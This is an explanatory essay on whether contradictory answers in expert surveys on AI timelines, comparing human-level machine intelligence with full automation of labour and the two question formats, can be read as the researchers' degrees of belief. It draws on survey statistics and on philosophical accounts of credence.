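# Whether incoherent AI timeline answers can be read as credences

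## What AI researchers were asked and how their answers conflict

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the ability to do all the work that people do. The largest set of expert timelines comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran with academic collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each edition asked people who publish at leading AI conferences to attach probabilities to future dates. Their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023, answers to one wording gave an even chance that machines could outdo people at everything by 2047, while answers to a closely related wording gave an even chance by 2116. This gap raises the question of whether the answers express what the researchers believe at all, which is a matter for philosophy as much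 as for forecasting.

### The surveys and their questions

The 2016 edition went to researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports replies from 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted, or 21%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the two later editions. The summer 2022 edition went to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences the previous year, and 738 (17%) took part. The October 2023 edition covered six publication venues and offered participants $50, and 2,778 people (15%) took part.

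Two of the questions concern human-level performance at every kind of work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the later editions, both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it, so FAOL could arrive while everyone still had a job.

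The lead-ins to the two questions differ. Before the HLMI question, respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, they forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that some participants got the HLMI question and different participants got the FAOL question. The 2023 HLMI dates are based on 1,714 answers and the FAOL dates on 774.

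Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimated the probability of reaching a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, a mistake in an earlier edition that the organisers kept so that results could be compared. Respondents were randomly assigned to one format for the whole survey.

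### How a published date comes about

Three points are not yet a forecast for every year, so the organisers draw a curve near them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves suited to waiting times, with two adjustable numbers: a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. On such a curve the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 1. If a respondent's pairs are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the software picks the *k* and *θ* that make the sum of squared misses, (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))², as small as possible. The organisers then average the curves of all respondents, year by year. "50% by 2047" means that the averaged curve crosses one half in 2047.

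The 50% figure for 2047 could easily match no respondent's answer. The people who answered the fixed-years question on HLMI in 2023 gave probabilities for 2033, 2043 and 2063, not for 2047. Averaging their curves can move the result further from any individual's view. If half the curves stood at 90% in 2047 and the other half at 10%, the average would be 50%, but no single curve would be close to that. Something similar happens with FAOL. In the reanalysis of the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the individual FAOL curves for 2080 and 2100 fell into two clusters, one close to 0 and one close to 1. The HLMI curves show no such split.

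A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points, and respondents never saw the curves fitted to their answers. Adamczewski cites a person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that hit all three points, the averaged result hardly changed. The choice between a mean and a median across respondents affects it much more. The gamma distribution therefore does not explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates.

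### Two conflicts

The headline dates from the three editions are these:

| Edition | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

Two of these figures have also been reported with slightly different values. The 2025 article gives the 2016 survey's date for FAOL as 2136 in its text and 2138 in its appendix. The original result was 122 years from 2016, which gives 2138, but the 2017 abstract rounds the 122 years to 120. The 2022 survey's date for HLMI was originally reported as 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the 2025 article, attribute the change to adjustments in code and data cleaning.

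The 50% date for FAOL was 77 years later than the one for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. The 10% dates are only 10 to 21 years apart. The gap is much wider at high probabilities. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method on the 2023 answers, the HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110 and the FAOL curve in 2843. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Grace and colleagues call it surprising. They reason that an occupation seems to be either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. They allow, however, that respondents may have understood the two questions differently.

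Answers also conflict between the two question formats. In 2023 the fixed-years answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the fixed-probabilities answers put it 17 years away, although both formats described the event in the same words. Grace and colleagues had found the same effect in all their forecasting questions in 2016, and they noted that the formats are logically equivalent except that they sample different points on a person's probability curve. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years, and "20 years" when asked when the chance reaches 50%. The organisers did not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, falls between them.

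Both conflicts are visible before any curve-fitting, in the median raw answers from 2023 that Adamczewski lists:

| Milestone | Format | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 |
| HLMI | Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 |
| FAOL | Fixed years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

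The most direct comparison between the milestones is at 20 years in the fixed-years format, because respondents gave a probability for the same year. The median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. For HLMI, changing the format doubles the wait for both a 10% chance (5 years against 10) and a 50% chance (20 against 40). For FAOL, the formats can be compared only at 10%, where the gap is proportionally smaller (40 years against 50).

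Respondents also reported how long they had worked in their own area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. Extending those rates in a straight line gives a median of 19 more years, close to the direct HLMI answer of 24 and far from the 93 for FAOL. The comparison is rough because human-level performance in one area is a much smaller achievement than human-level performance in all of them.

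Among 20 works citing the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of them gave only the HLMI date. Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers to the two questions, which gives a 50% chance by 2073 when medians are used instead of means. Pooling makes selective quotation harder, but it also hides the conflict behind a date that neither question produced.

The 2023 edition appears to be the latest with published dates, and an April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still quotes its figure of 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has more recent numbers, but they come from a different panel and concern a different event. The median expert gives an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence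 exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Artificial general intelligence is defined here as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

### Are the numbers degrees of belief?

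A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone is as confident that a tram will come within five minutes as they are that a fair coin will land heads, their credence that the tram will come in that time is 0.5.

A stated probability is the number a person gives when asked, and it may or may not reflect a credence. For example, a guest whose credence that she will make it to a party is 0.5 may tell the host "ninety per cent" out of politeness. The survey collected stated probabilities, and its design does not guarantee that they reflect credences.

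Probabilities are coherent when they jointly obey the laws of probability. A customer who is 60% confident that a parcel will arrive by Wednesday, but only 40% confident that it will arrive by Friday, has incoherent credences, because any parcel that arrives by Wednesday has also arrived by Friday. Some respondents made the same mistake, giving a milestone a lower probability for a later year than for an earlier one. Grace and colleagues removed 555 such answers from the 2023 data, given by 206 of the 2,752 people who answered this type of question. The researchers also removed 117 answers whose three probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere. Those people presumably thought they were dividing 100% among three dates. After these removals, the three probabilities within each answer are coherent, but answers to different questions still conflict.

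Suppose a researcher gives 50% to HLMI by 2047 and 15% to FAOL by 2047. The 50% is the published aggregate, and the 15% is an illustrative value between the 10% that the aggregate FAOL curve reaches in 2037 and the 20% it reaches around 2051. No respondent gave both answers, because nobody was asked both questions, but someone whose answers matched the two aggregates would give roughly this pair. The question is whether the two numbers are that person's degrees of belief.

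There are four ways to read such answers. They may be noisy reports, in which case the researcher has a definite credence in each proposition but reports it with random error. They may be samples from imprecise credences, in which case the researcher's confidence covers a range, say from 10% to 60%, and the wording of the question influences which number in the range they give. They may express comparative judgements or attitudes, such as being more confident of HLMI than of FAOL or being generally impressed by recent progress, which the researcher turned into a number only because the form required one. Or they may be uninformative, because the researcher had no view before being asked and made up an answer.

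## Whether the answers contradict each other, and whose beliefs are at fault

All four readings assume that there is a conflict to explain. The charge that researchers have incoherent credences about HLMI and FAOL rests on three claims:

1. HLMI entails FAOL, so FAOL by a given year must be at least as probable as HLMI by that year.
2. The answers reverse this order.
3. The same people hold both views.

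The reversal is easy to confirm. In the fixed-years format, the average 2023 respondent gave HLMI an 18.3% chance by 2033 and a 34.7% chance by 2043. The averages for FAOL were 6.0% and 12.3%. These are averages of raw answers from Adamczewski, so curve-fitting did not produce the reversal. The entailment and the claim about the same people are less secure.

### Does HLMI entail FAOL?

FAOL could arrive by 2047 either with HLMI or without it, so

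P(FAOL) = P(FAOL and HLMI) + P(FAOL without HLMI).

If HLMI entails FAOL, the first term on the right is P(HLMI). The second cannot be negative, so P(FAOL) is at least P(HLMI). The example answers, 50% for HLMI and 15% for FAOL by 2047, break this rule by 35 percentage points.

Whether HLMI entails FAOL depends on what counts as a task. The definition of FAOL refers to an occupation as a task when it describes machines that "carry out the task" better and more cheaply than human workers. If occupations are tasks, HLMI covers all of them, including being a surgeon, so it entails FAOL directly. If an occupation is instead a bundle of tasks, the argument needs another step, because machines that each do one part of a nurse's shift can't replace the nurse unless something decides which part comes next. But deciding what comes next and passing work between machines are also tasks, so HLMI still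 entails FAOL for a respondent who takes "every task" literally.

A respondent who thinks of tasks as short and well specified could consistently expect machines to be able to do every task while some occupations remain out of reach. The survey somewhat encouraged this way of thinking, since its list of 39 tasks includes folding laundry and assembling a LEGO set.

Another difference in wording points the opposite way. HLMI requires that machines "can" do the work, whereas FAOL requires only that they "could be built" to do it. Read strictly, FAOL is the weaker condition, so if anything it should be met sooner.

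Grace and colleagues write that achieving HLMI seems either to imply FAOL "or suggest being close", since occupations might only be closely connected with tasks. The weaker claim, that FAOL would be close, can also be tested. Suppose FAOL always follows HLMI within *d* years. Then FAOL by year *t* + *d* must be at least as probable as HLMI by year *t*. The 50% dates from 2023 would require *d* to be at least 69 years. At 20%, where Adamczewski's rerun gives 2031 and 2051, 20 years would be enough. At 80%, *d* would have to exceed 700 years, although that figure relies on extending the curves far beyond the dates in the fixed-years questions. A person could reasonably expect 20 years between the last task and the last job, but it is hard to describe a 69-year delay as close.

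In the 2024 preprint of their article, the organisers suggested two more specific misreadings, based partly on their experience testing the questions. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have taken FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines.

Other answers in the survey are evidence against physical work being the main explanation. If physical work were the main obstacle, surgeons should be harder to automate than AI researchers, but in the aggregate forecast AI researchers are automated later than surgeons, and both later than HLMI. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences, with 77.

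The adoption reading is harder to dismiss. The definition included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. Anyone who read the phrase that way could coherently give FAOL a much lower probability than HLMI.

### The assumption about disruption

The HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the answers give the probability of HLMI if no such disruption happens. The FAOL question did not include this assumption. A researcher who expects a war or another catastrophe to halt science could therefore coherently give a high number for HLMI and a low one for FAOL.

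The size of the gap determines how likely the disruption would have to be. Let N be the proposition that no major disruption happens before the date in question. If HLMI entails FAOL, then

P(FAOL) ≥ P(HLMI) ≥ P(HLMI and N) = P(HLMI given N) × P(N).

For the worked pair, 0.15 ≥ 0.5 × P(N), so P(N) is at most 0.3. The researcher must therefore think a major disruption by 2047 is at least 70% likely.

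A straight line between the known points on the aggregate FAOL curve gives about 17% for 2047 instead of the illustrative 15%. This lowers the required chance of disruption slightly, to 66%. The raw averages give similar results for earlier dates:

| Date | HLMI, assuming no disruption | FAOL | Least probability of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 18.3% | 6.0% | 67% |
| 2043 | 34.7% | 12.3% | 65% |
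| 2047, interpolated | 50% | 17% | 66% |
| 2047, worked pair | 50% | 15% | 70% |

Someone whose answers matched the averages would have to believe there was at least about a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science within ten years of the survey. This minimum assumes that FAOL never arrives after a disruption or before HLMI. If either were possible, the chance of disruption would have to be higher.

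The answers about single occupations suggest that respondents did not expect such a disruption. These answers came from the same people who answered the FAOL question, and they also carried no assumption about disruption. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave retail sales a 50% chance of being automatable by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. Suppose a person gave that 90% and also thought a disruption by 2043 was 65% likely. Even if automation were certain without a disruption, it would have to be about 85% likely with one. That is possible, for example if shop work becomes automatable before the disruption begins, but it means expecting a catastrophe that holds back the full automation of labour and barely affects the automation of shops. It seems more likely that most people who answered the FAOL question were not thinking about disruption at all.

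Thinking about single occupations first may well have lowered people's FAOL estimates by bringing hard cases to mind. But this does not make the answers compatible, because the earlier questions do not change what FAOL means. They could only explain how a contradiction arose, whereas the assumption about disruption changes what the question asks and so could in principle remove the contradiction.

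### From two groups to one person

If one researcher gives HLMI by 2047 a 50% chance and a colleague gives FAOL by 2047 a 15% chance, they disagree, but neither has contradicted themselves. Each respondent to the 2023 survey was asked only one of these questions, so the survey may seem unable to show that anyone is incoherent.

Random assignment still allows a limited inference. Suppose each person would have answered *h* to the HLMI question and *f* to the FAOL question. If *f* were at least as large as *h* for everyone, the average *f* would be at least as large as the average *h*. Because the organisers assigned the questions at random, each group's average estimates the average that everyone would have given. So if the FAOL average is lower by more than chance can explain, *f* must be smaller than *h* for some people.

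Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 22-point difference for 2043. In the fixed-years format, 837 people answered the HLMI question, and about half of the 774 FAOL respondents should have had the same format. With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference is at most about 3 percentage points, however widely the answers vary. Skipped questions do not explain the difference either, since over 90% of the people who saw each question answered it. Even if a tenth of the FAOL group had skipped the question and all of them would have answered "100%", including them would raise the average only from 12.3% to about 21%.

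The spread of answers gives a rough minimum for how many people would reverse the order. Half of the FAOL answers for 2043 were 2% or lower, while at most 15% of the HLMI answers were below 4%. Even if everyone in that 15% would also have been in the low half on FAOL, 35% of people would still have given FAOL 2% or less and HLMI 4% or more. If the people most optimistic about HLMI would also have been most optimistic about FAOL, nearly everyone would reverse the order. The published figures do not show where between 35% and nearly 100% the true share lies.

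This inference concerns what people would have written if they had received the other version of the survey, not what they would write if they saw both questions on one page. Psychologists have studied that difference with a simpler rule, that "A and B" cannot be more probable than B alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, call a violation a conjunction error when it emerges from comparing separate groups, and a conjunction fallacy when one person makes the comparison directly. In a study that closely resembles the AI survey, one group of mostly professional forecasters at a 1982 forecasting congress estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean)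 was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

People sometimes judge probabilities incoherently even when they see both options. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% wrongly chose the second. Doctoral students in decision science made the mistake just as often when the two statements appeared among six others. But only 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made it when they rated the statements in a format where the relation between them was obvious. AI researchers also have quantitative training, so many of them might correct themselves if reminded that jobs consist of tasks, but the surveys did not include such a reminder.

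### The conflict between question formats

Most of these complications don't apply to the conflict between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, because the questions in both formats are about a single event, under the same assumption about disruption.

In 2023, at least half of the fixed-probabilities respondents gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If everyone had been consistent, the median fixed-years answer for 20 years would have been at least 50%, but it was 30%.

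The averages also imply a minimum share of inconsistent people, though a lower one. The average fixed-probabilities curve reaches 50% after 17 years, so it is at least that high after 20 years, when the average fixed-years answer is 34.7%. One person's answers can differ by at most 100 points, so an average difference of 15 points requires at least 15% of people to give lower probabilities in the fixed-years format than their fixed-probabilities answers would imply. This estimate relies on the fitted curves, whereas the comparison of medians does not.

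The effect also appears when the milestone is defined differently. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The fixed-probabilities format produced timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-years format. In a statistical model that also included respondents' backgrounds, the format was the only significant predictor.

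Some respondents may still have misread the question. A few in the AI Impacts surveys typed a calendar year where the form asked for a number of years, and the organisers converted those answers. But the question has no obvious second meaning that would double the predicted wait for HLMI, whereas different readings of "task" and "occupation" could explain the gap between those answers. The format conflict is therefore better evidence than the task and occupation conflict that the answers themselves are inconsistent, even though its gap in dates is smaller.

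People are much more consistent when the numbers that have to fit together are on the same form. Zhang and colleagues excluded 12 of about 310 sets of forecasts, or 4%, because the probabilities failed to rise over time. The comparable share of respondents in the 2023 survey was about 7%. Most respondents were therefore paying some attention to consistency, but researchers might still miss the HLMI conflict, because seeing how tasks relate to jobs is harder than keeping three dates in order.

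### Beliefs, dispositions and misreadings

The original charge is that researchers have incoherent beliefs. A researcher with such beliefs understands both definitions and is, at the same time, 50% confident of HLMI by 2047 and 15% confident of FAOL by 2047. The assumption about disruption does not explain the difference, because the researcher considers a disruption unlikely.

A disposition to give incoherent answers is a weaker failing than incoherent beliefs. A researcher might write "50%" on one form and "15%" on the other without having both degrees of confidence. The researcher might think of recent progress when reading "machine intelligence" and of surgeons when reading "occupations", and work out a new number each time. Adamczewski acknowledges a similar possibility in a footnote, noting that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" given how much the answers depend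 on wording.

A researcher who misunderstood a question may have coherent credences about something other than what the organisers meant. For instance, someone can coherently be 50% confident that machines will be able to do every short, well-specified task by 2047 and 15% confident that employers will have automated all jobs by then.

Tversky and Kahneman propose telling errors from misunderstandings by how people respond to an explanation. People who made a real error tend to agree that the mistake was conceptual and that they should have known better, while people who misunderstood tend to say that they knew the right answer all along and that the problem was verbal. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted a group of physicians with their conjunction fallacies, most seemed "surprised and dismayed", and none defended their answers. In another study, most people thought that a description was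 more likely to fit a gym teacher than a teacher. Tversky and Kahneman could not decide whether this was an error or a misunderstanding, because people may have taken "teacher" to mean a teacher of something other than gym. The same ambiguity could arise with "task" if respondents took it to exclude whole jobs.

A follow-up survey could put both questions to the same people, explain how they are related and ask what each person had taken "task" to mean. This would identify many misreadings. It would be less useful for separating incoherent beliefs from incoherent dispositions, because a researcher who sees both answers and raises their FAOL answer from 15% to 50% may be correcting a belief about FAOL or forming one for the first time.

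## What it takes to have a credence

A researcher who knows that HLMI entails FAOL, and who expects no major disruption to science, might answer 50% for HLMI by 2047 and 15% for FAOL by the same year. If she raises her FAOL answer after seeing the two together, she has corrected a credence only if she already had one. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a credence. On some accounts she can be 50% confident of HLMI and 15% confident of FAOL, while on others this is impossible, even if she gave both answers sincerely.

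### Betting prices

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability theory, tied degrees of confidence to bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if HLMI arrives by 2047 and nothing otherwise. On the betting account, a person's credence in HLMI by 2047 is the price in dollars at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is $0.50, her credence is 0.5.

Credences of this kind can be incoherent because people can price tickets one at a time. If the researcher would trade the HLMI ticket at 50 cents and a similar FAOL ticket at 15 cents, her credences are 0.5 and 0.15. The FAOL ticket pays out whenever the HLMI ticket does, yet she values it less. This exposes her to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. The survey involved no bets, however, so her two answers give her credences only if she would trade at the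 figures she wrote.

The trouble with this account is that prices depend on more than confidence. Suppose the researcher is exactly as confident of HLMI by 2047 as she is that a fair coin will land heads, but expects an extra dollar to be worth only half as much to her if HLMI arrives, because she would already have most of what she wants. She settles the bet in 2047. If she buys the ticket at a price *q*, she gains 1 − *q* dollars of half value if HLMI has arrived and loses *q* dollars of full value if it hasn't. She breaks even when

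0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5 × q,

which gives *q* = 1/3. Her price is 33 cents, so on the betting account her credence is 0.33, although she is as confident of HLMI as of heads.

According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti worried that bets could mislead, because the value of money is not proportional to its amount and people facing a bookmaker have reasons to hide their opinions. These worries make sense only if a person's opinion is something other than the price they set on a bet. De Finetti did call his betting criterion an "operational definition", but Berkovitz argues that he meant a way of measuring opinions, which nobody can observe directly. On this reading, the betting account can accommodate the objection that bets mislead, but it no longer explains what a credence is.

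De Finetti also held that only verifiable propositions have probabilities. FAOL is hard to verify because it arrives once machines *could be built* for every occupation, even if nobody builds them, so a bookmaker would struggle to decide when to pay out. A researcher might refuse to name a price for that reason and still think that FAOL by 2047 is unlikely.

### What preferences reveal

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s looked at preferences in general, not only at bets for money. Their starting point is the theory of expected utility, which ranks each option by the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

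EU(option) = Σ p(s) × u(outcome of the option in s),

where *s* runs over the ways the world might be, *p* is a probability function and *u* measures how much the person wants each outcome. A representation theorem works backwards from preferences to *p* and *u*. In the typical version that Meacham and Weisberg (2011) give in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there is exactly one probability function and, apart from the choice of scale, exactly one utility function whose expected utilities rank the options as the person does. One of the usual axioms is transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. On the preference account, the person's credences are the values of this *p*.

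A simple choice shows how preferences carry information about *p*. Offer someone either $100 if HLMI arrives by 2047 or $100 if FAOL does. The difference in expected utility between the two tickets is

[p(HLMI) − p(FAOL)] × [u($100) − u($0)].

Anyone who wants the money and prefers the HLMI ticket must therefore have a higher *p* for HLMI than for FAOL. We can find the exact value by comparing the ticket with lotteries whose odds are known. If she is indifferent between the HLMI ticket and one that pays $100 when a fair coin lands heads, her *p* for HLMI is 0.5.

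If the researcher's preferences match her answers, she prefers the HLMI ticket. But no probability function gives HLMI a higher value than FAOL when the first entails the second, so no *p* fits her preferences. The theorem yields a function only for people who satisfy the axioms, and she has violated them. On the strict preference account, then, the worked pair cannot consist of credences, and she has no credences about anything else either, even whether her tram will be on time, because *p* has to fit all of a person's preferences at once.

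This verdict isn't specific to AI researchers, because if credences required perfectly orderly preferences, hardly anyone would have them. Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments in which people reliably violate the axioms, along with everyday departures from expected utility. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

Defenders can loosen the requirement by saying that a person's credences are roughly those the theorem would yield for similar but orderly preferences. For the worked pair, though, orderly preferences could come from raising FAOL to 50%, lowering HLMI to 15% or moving both to 32.5%, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the others. Defenders can also use the credences the researcher would have if her preferences satisfied the axioms but, as Meacham and Weisberg object, that leaves her actual credences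 unknown. Philosophers could instead define "degree of belief" as whatever the theorem yields, but then the term would not apply to most of the people whose beliefs they wanted to understand.

Even orderly preferences may not reveal what someone believes. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences satisfy the axioms, is hit on the head and acquires the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty while keeping his old preferences. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem yields the same probabilities and utilities as before, but they no longer describe his credences and desires. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that such theorems don't guarantee that the constructed function matches a person's degrees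 of belief.

The choice of a *probability* function is also partly an assumption. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that unless we assume expected utility, the same preferences are compatible with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, we can replace every probability with its square and suppose that people weight outcomes by the square root of their degree of belief. Their preferences stay the same, but their degrees of belief that a fair coin will land heads or tails are now 0.25 each, which add up to 0.5. The draft paper *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses whether such alternatives describe different minds or only use different notation, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. If the minds differ, preferences alone cannot determine credences.

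Ramsey moved away from treating the theory as psychology. According to the archive's summary of his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he came to read subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. The worked pair fails that condition, but we cannot determine from that failure what the researcher believes.

### The best interpretation of a whole person

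Preferences are only part of the evidence about what someone thinks. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything that has reached his senses and everything he would do in other circumstances, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis's answer is that Karl's attitudes are the ones that best fit a set of common-sense principles. Three of these bear directly on credences:

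- Charity: Karl should believe what it would be reasonable for someone with his evidence and training to believe.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that his actions maximise expected utility.
- Manifestation: unless Karl has a reason to deceive, the things he is disposed to say should normally be things he believes.

The fit only has to be "more or less" right, so Karl can lapse occasionally and still have his beliefs. Several assignments of credences therefore fit the worked pair. If the researcher's credences are 0.5 and 0.15, they match what she wrote but she is unreasonable. If she has the same credence in both milestones, she is reasonable but one of her answers was a slip, either the 15% (if her credence is 0.5) or the 50% (if it is 0.15).

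We have to choose between these interpretations by looking at the rest of her life. If she chooses projects, saves for retirement and advises her students as though every job might well be automatable by 2047, the best interpretation is probably that she has a credence of 0.5 in both. If she plans her research around the arrival of HLMI but her family's careers around the continued need for human workers, incoherent credences may explain her behaviour better than coherent ones. And if nothing she does favours one interpretation over the others, there is no fact about which credences she has. Lewis accepts that this can happen when no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good, and he suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example.

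Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that the interpretation has to work for people in general, not just for one person. He compares Karl to a pocket calculator. If a hardware state stores a particular number in calculators of that model, it also stores that number in a defective unit where it has unusual effects. In the same way, a brain state could be 50% confidence in someone who doesn't act on it, if it leads most people to act as 50% confidence should. On this view, Holmes has Moriarty's beliefs after the blow, despite what he does, because he is in states that amount to those beliefs in people generally.

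Such failures must remain exceptional, however. The survey figures suggest that at least 35% of respondents would have put HLMI and FAOL in the wrong order, which is too many to count as exceptional. But AI forecasts make up a tiny part of anyone's opinions, and the same researchers presumably act sensibly on their confidence about trams and deadlines. The doubt therefore applies only to their credences about HLMI and FAOL, where little else in their behaviour helps to choose an interpretation.

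Lewis offers two ways to describe a person when the best interpretations tie. The first is to attribute only what those interpretations share. If one interpretation gives the researcher a credence of 0.5 in both milestones and another gives her 0.15 in both, they share the result that she is no more confident of HLMI than of FAOL, which is the opposite of what she wrote. The second, which Lewis calls more daring, is to attribute everything in all of them, so that she is both 50% and 15% confident of each milestone.

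Charity is the weak point of this account for AI timelines. An interpreter who favours reasonable beliefs may dismiss the 15% as a slip even if the researcher really is less confident of FAOL. The interpreter also needs a standard for what is reasonable, and Lewis openly takes it from the interpreter's own opinions. That works well enough for whether snow is white, but people who have studied AI disagree by decades about when it will match human workers, so different interpreters would find different credences reasonable. Lewis's more careful version requires only that a single method of reasoning could lead the interpreter and Karl each from their own evidence to their own beliefs. This allows for differences in evidence but doesn't help much when people disagree about which method to use.

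### Degree of belief as a basic notion

In *What are degrees of belief?*, Eriksson and Hájek argue that all these analyses fail, whether they rely on bets, preferences or the role of belief in decisions more generally. They propose treating "degree of belief" as a primitive concept, used without defining it in other terms. Geometry treats "point" similarly, with axioms that relate points to lines but no definition of a point in simpler terms. The corresponding theory for degrees of belief is probabilism, the view that people have degrees of belief and that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

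A researcher who is less than fully rational can then have credences of 0.5 in HLMI and 0.15 in FAOL. This preserves the ordinary idea that coherence is a standard people can fail to meet. Meacham and Weisberg raise a related objection to the preference account, arguing that there would be no point in telling people they ought to be coherent maximisers of expected utility if having credences automatically made them so.

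But the possibility of incoherent credences is not evidence that anyone has them. Treating credence as primitive also leaves it unclear why a person's credence is 0.5 rather than 0.4. One reply is that people can compare their confidence with events of known chance. The researcher might be as confident of HLMI by 2047 as of drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 50 of them red, and as confident of FAOL by then as of drawing a red ball if only 15 were red. A primitivist can treat these matches as fallible evidence of credences, much as a doctor treats a patient's rating of pain. The matches would support the charge of incoherence if the researcher still gave them after being reminded that HLMI entails FAOL. If they changed every time someone asked, the case for a credence of exactly 0.15 would be weak.

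Meacham and Weisberg prefer a similarly modest starting point, in which credence is a theoretical notion derived from everyday talk of confidence. They leave it to psychologists to find out how credences behave and whether the notion is viable at all. This seems the most sensible approach for the worked pair, because it doesn't rule out incoherent credences by definition and it makes their existence depend on evidence about how researchers think, which two numbers on a form cannot provide.

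### Confidence and beliefs about probabilities

The survey answers might also express beliefs about probabilities rather than credences. Being 50% confident that HLMI will arrive by 2047 is different from believing that the probability of HLMI by 2047 is 50%, where the probability could be an objective chance or the degree of support that the evidence provides.

A person's credence in an outcome can differ from what she knows about its chance. Suppose a magician is about to toss a coin that has either two heads or two tails, and an onlooker has no idea which. Her credence in heads is 0.5, but she is certain that the chance of heads is either 0 or 100%.

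Someone unsure about a chance can let her credence be the average of the possible values, weighted by her confidence in each. Suppose a researcher is 55% confident that the chance of FAOL by 2047 is 15%, and 45% confident that it is 93%. Her credence in FAOL by 2047 is then

0.55 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.93 ≈ 0.50.

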